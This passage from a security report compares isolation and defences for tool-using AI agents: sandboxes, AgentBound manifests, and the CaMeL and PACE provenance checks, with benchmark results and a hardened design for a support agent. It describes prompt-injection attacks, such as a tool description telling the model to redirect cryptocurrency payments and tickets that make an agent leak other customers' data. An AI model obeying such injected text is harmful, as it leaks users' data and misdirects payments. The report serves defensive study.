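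Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products. Code that Claude writes on the claude.ai website runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses a sandbox built into the user's operating system, partly because its users are developers who can judge a command that needs more access. Cowork's users often can't judge such commands, so Anthropic runs the agent inside a full virtual machine.

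The virtual machine caused new problems. When it failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't inspect activity inside the machine. Anthropic instead lets administrators export a log afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic also moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, updates broke them, and some had to communicate with programs on the host. It now treats them like any other software the user installs. That is reasonable on a desktop where an administrator has chosen the servers, but the virtual machine now isolates only the code the model runs, not the local tools. An agent without an interpreter would get almost no protection from this design. NVIDIA describes a similar gap in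 other products, which sandbox command-line tools but run file-editing and search tools outside the sandbox.

In Anthropic's experience, the mature isolation software held, while the proxy its own engineers had written failed. Operators should therefore prefer established software and keep any custom parts small.

### AgentBound: permission lists for tool servers

Phone apps already have to declare what they need, such as the camera or the internet. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, applies this idea to MCP servers. Each server has a manifest that lists general permissions, such as reading files or contacting the network. The user then fills in the details, such as which folder or web address, and AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that blocks everything else. The server's code doesn't have to change.

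Few servers have a manifest, so the researchers had language models write them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, who accepted 17, rejected four and were still discussing another four. The other 71 got no reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is therefore based on only the 21 manifests that developers accepted or rejected. A comparison with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers is more informative. It found agreement on 787 of 816 individual permissions. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which make a server fail without making it less safe.

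The researchers also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks on eight and some of those on a ninth. For example, it stopped a maps server that secretly sent its requests to a different address, because that address wasn't on the list. It failed on the other five because those attacks stayed within the permissions. In one, a time server's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool. In another, an attacker could inject text into a database query that the server was allowed to make.

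These failures matter because most servers need dangerous permissions to work. According to the generated manifests, 83 per cent contact the network and 80 per cent read environment variables, where keys are usually stored. AgentBound would have stopped Google's Toolbox from reaching unlisted internal systems, but it would not have protected the GitLab server's token, which leaked through GitLab itself.

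AgentBound also leaves a gap because it downloads and installs a server's package inside the container before it restricts the network. A malicious installation script in the package could probably send out any keys already in the container before then. An operator can avoid this by building the image in advance, without keys.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest that adds an expiry date and the publisher's signature. This would help an operator notice a changed server, but nobody has tested the design in production.

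### CaMeL and PACE: checking where data came from

A permission list can't distinguish an email the user wanted from one an attacker wanted. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) tries to make that distinction by separating planning from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values such as dates or names from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy and permits or refuses the call.

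Suppose the worker asks for a reply about the parcel in ticket 4812. The plan might be to read the ticket, extract the parcel number, look it up and email the customer. An injected instruction could corrupt the parcel number, but it couldn't add a second email to the plan.

CaMeL gives an interpreter even to agents that had none. The interpreter accepts only a restricted form of Python and works through the plan's syntax tree itself, which is much safer than passing text to `eval`. But it is still a new execution surface, and its developers have to get the restrictions right.

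CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested it on 96 tasks and 108 attacks in which text in one field imitates the boundary between fields. Such text in a ticket could make the model mistake the attacker's address for the customer's. The attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 25.0 per cent with no policies, 23.1 per cent with normal policies and zero in strict mode. Strict mode also counts indirect influence. If the plan sends a refund only when a ticket contains certain words, strict mode treats the refund as influenced by the ticket.

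Strict policies also block legitimate work. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, say CaMeL completes 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a rival system, found that CaMeL's policies blocked every attack in its tests but agents completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, one kind of attack succeeded in 138 of 141 attempts against one model.

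Defences of this kind seem unable to stop one type of attack. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker wrote the bill, the agent has to follow the attacker's file to do its task. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems failed on cases like this, and plausibly interprets such cases as a limit of the approach.

CaMeL also requires a lot of preparation. Someone has to write a policy for each tool, and the tool's description must specify the format of its results, because the planning model never receives them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add these details to two benchmarks. Using two models is also slower and more expensive. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it would not have stopped the phishing test at Anthropic in which an employee pasted in the malicious prompt. Tallam and Miller note that it doesn't inspect the final answer, so on its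 own it might not have stopped EchoLeak.

Each CaMeL policy checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule such as "close or escalate the ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs, and has the model repair any plan that fails.

PACE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, lets the model work normally and checks each tool call just before it runs. It first records where the call's arguments came from and checks whether protected data or untrusted text could influence a dangerous action. It then checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects, including the recipient or file involved. PACE derives this authority only from the user's request, so text from a web page or ticket can't expand it. PACE also checks the final answer, which makes it better suited to stopping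 attacks like EchoLeak.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. The table shows their AgentDojo results for the most successful group of attacks against each model and defence.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | CaMeL | PACE | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
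| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

PACE's developers ran this comparison, and CaMeL's results might improve with better policies. PACE relied on policies and tool descriptions that its developers had prepared for each benchmark, and an operator would have to write their own. In 30 test cases where an attacker could adapt over many attempts, the attacker succeeded in none with PACE and in 21 without it. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a true success rate against PACE as high as 11 per cent.

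PACE's effect on usefulness is less certain than it appears in the table. On the full benchmarks, PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. On a smaller set of cases used to study PACE's parts, completion on one benchmark fell from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent. Checking the request's authority provided most of the protection. The check on data sources, used alone, cut AgentDojo completion from 76.8 to 13.6 per cent because it blocked many legitimate calls.

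PACE can miss protected data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, and can't detect effects that a tool's description omits. Its mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested. On one benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

Neither defence examines a tool's own code. Both would probably have let the hotel search through as an ordinary request for hotels in a city with a strange name. They also wouldn't have helped in the seven cases where the attacker didn't have to deceive a model.

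### What official guidance covers

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. In a summary, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privileges, monitoring and human oversight. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the full guidance, groups the risks into five categories that don't depend on whether an agent can run code: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

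Under the NSA's May 2026 MCP guidance, operators should consider any tool call potentially high-risk and restrict the tool the same way whether it runs a shell command, queries a database or contacts an outside service. The guidance doesn't cover agents without code execution separately.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first on its list for MCP. Dhamsania cites an analysis in which only two of the ten categories concern text that the agent reads. The other eight concern infrastructure, such as credentials and identity, so they apply whether or not the agent has a code interpreter.

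This shared treatment is mostly right, since a database query or web request caused serious harm in several of the cases. But it gives operators little help deciding when lighter measures are enough. An operator who followed the NSA's advice literally would isolate the opening-hours agent's two functions as carefully as a shell.

The NSA recommends filtering proxies, but it warns that those designed for MCP are limited and still maturing. This is more cautious than Dhamsania's account, which says that Microsoft and the NSA both recommend enforcing identity and permissions in a layer in front of every tool server.

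### The support agent, hardened

The highest-ranked risk was a ticket that makes the agent leak data. To prevent this, the retailer has to limit both what the agent can read and where it can send data. Letting the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket isn't enough, because that customer may be the attacker. Instructions injected in the ticket could make the agent open other people's tickets and include their contents in an ordinary reply.

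These changes would do most of the work:

1. A small proxy holds the helpdesk token. It returns the ticket that the worker opened and earlier tickets from the same customer, and refuses all others. The application, not the model, supplies the ticket number.
2. The email tool takes the recipient from the helpdesk's record, and the worker reads each message before it goes out.
3. A parcel-tracking tool, which accepts only a courier and a parcel number and checks any redirect, replaces the fetch tool.
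4. The ticket and tracking servers each run in their own container under their own account. One can contact only the proxy, and the other only the listed couriers. Neither can reach the metadata service.
5. The worker's page shows answers as plain text.
6. Staff control the launch commands and software versions, and the agent's account can't change either.
7. The email vendor's token permits sending but not reading, since the agent never reads the mailbox.
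8. The retailer gets an alert if any component starts an unexpected program.

The article search can stay in the agent process if it sends the model's text to the database separately from the query. A virtual machine would add little protection unless the retailer starts converting customers' attachments.

The agent is somewhat less useful because it can't follow links from customers, compare similar complaints from different customers or reply without a worker. The retailer might eventually use something like PACE to relax the restriction on replies, but it would first have to describe every tool's effects and test the result on its own tickets.

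A malicious ticket could still make the agent draft a false promise of a refund, and a hurried worker might send it. Attackers who broke into the email vendor could still send phishing messages from the support address, though they could no longer use the agent's token to read the mailbox. The helpdesk company would still hold every ticket on its own machines, where none of these measures apply.
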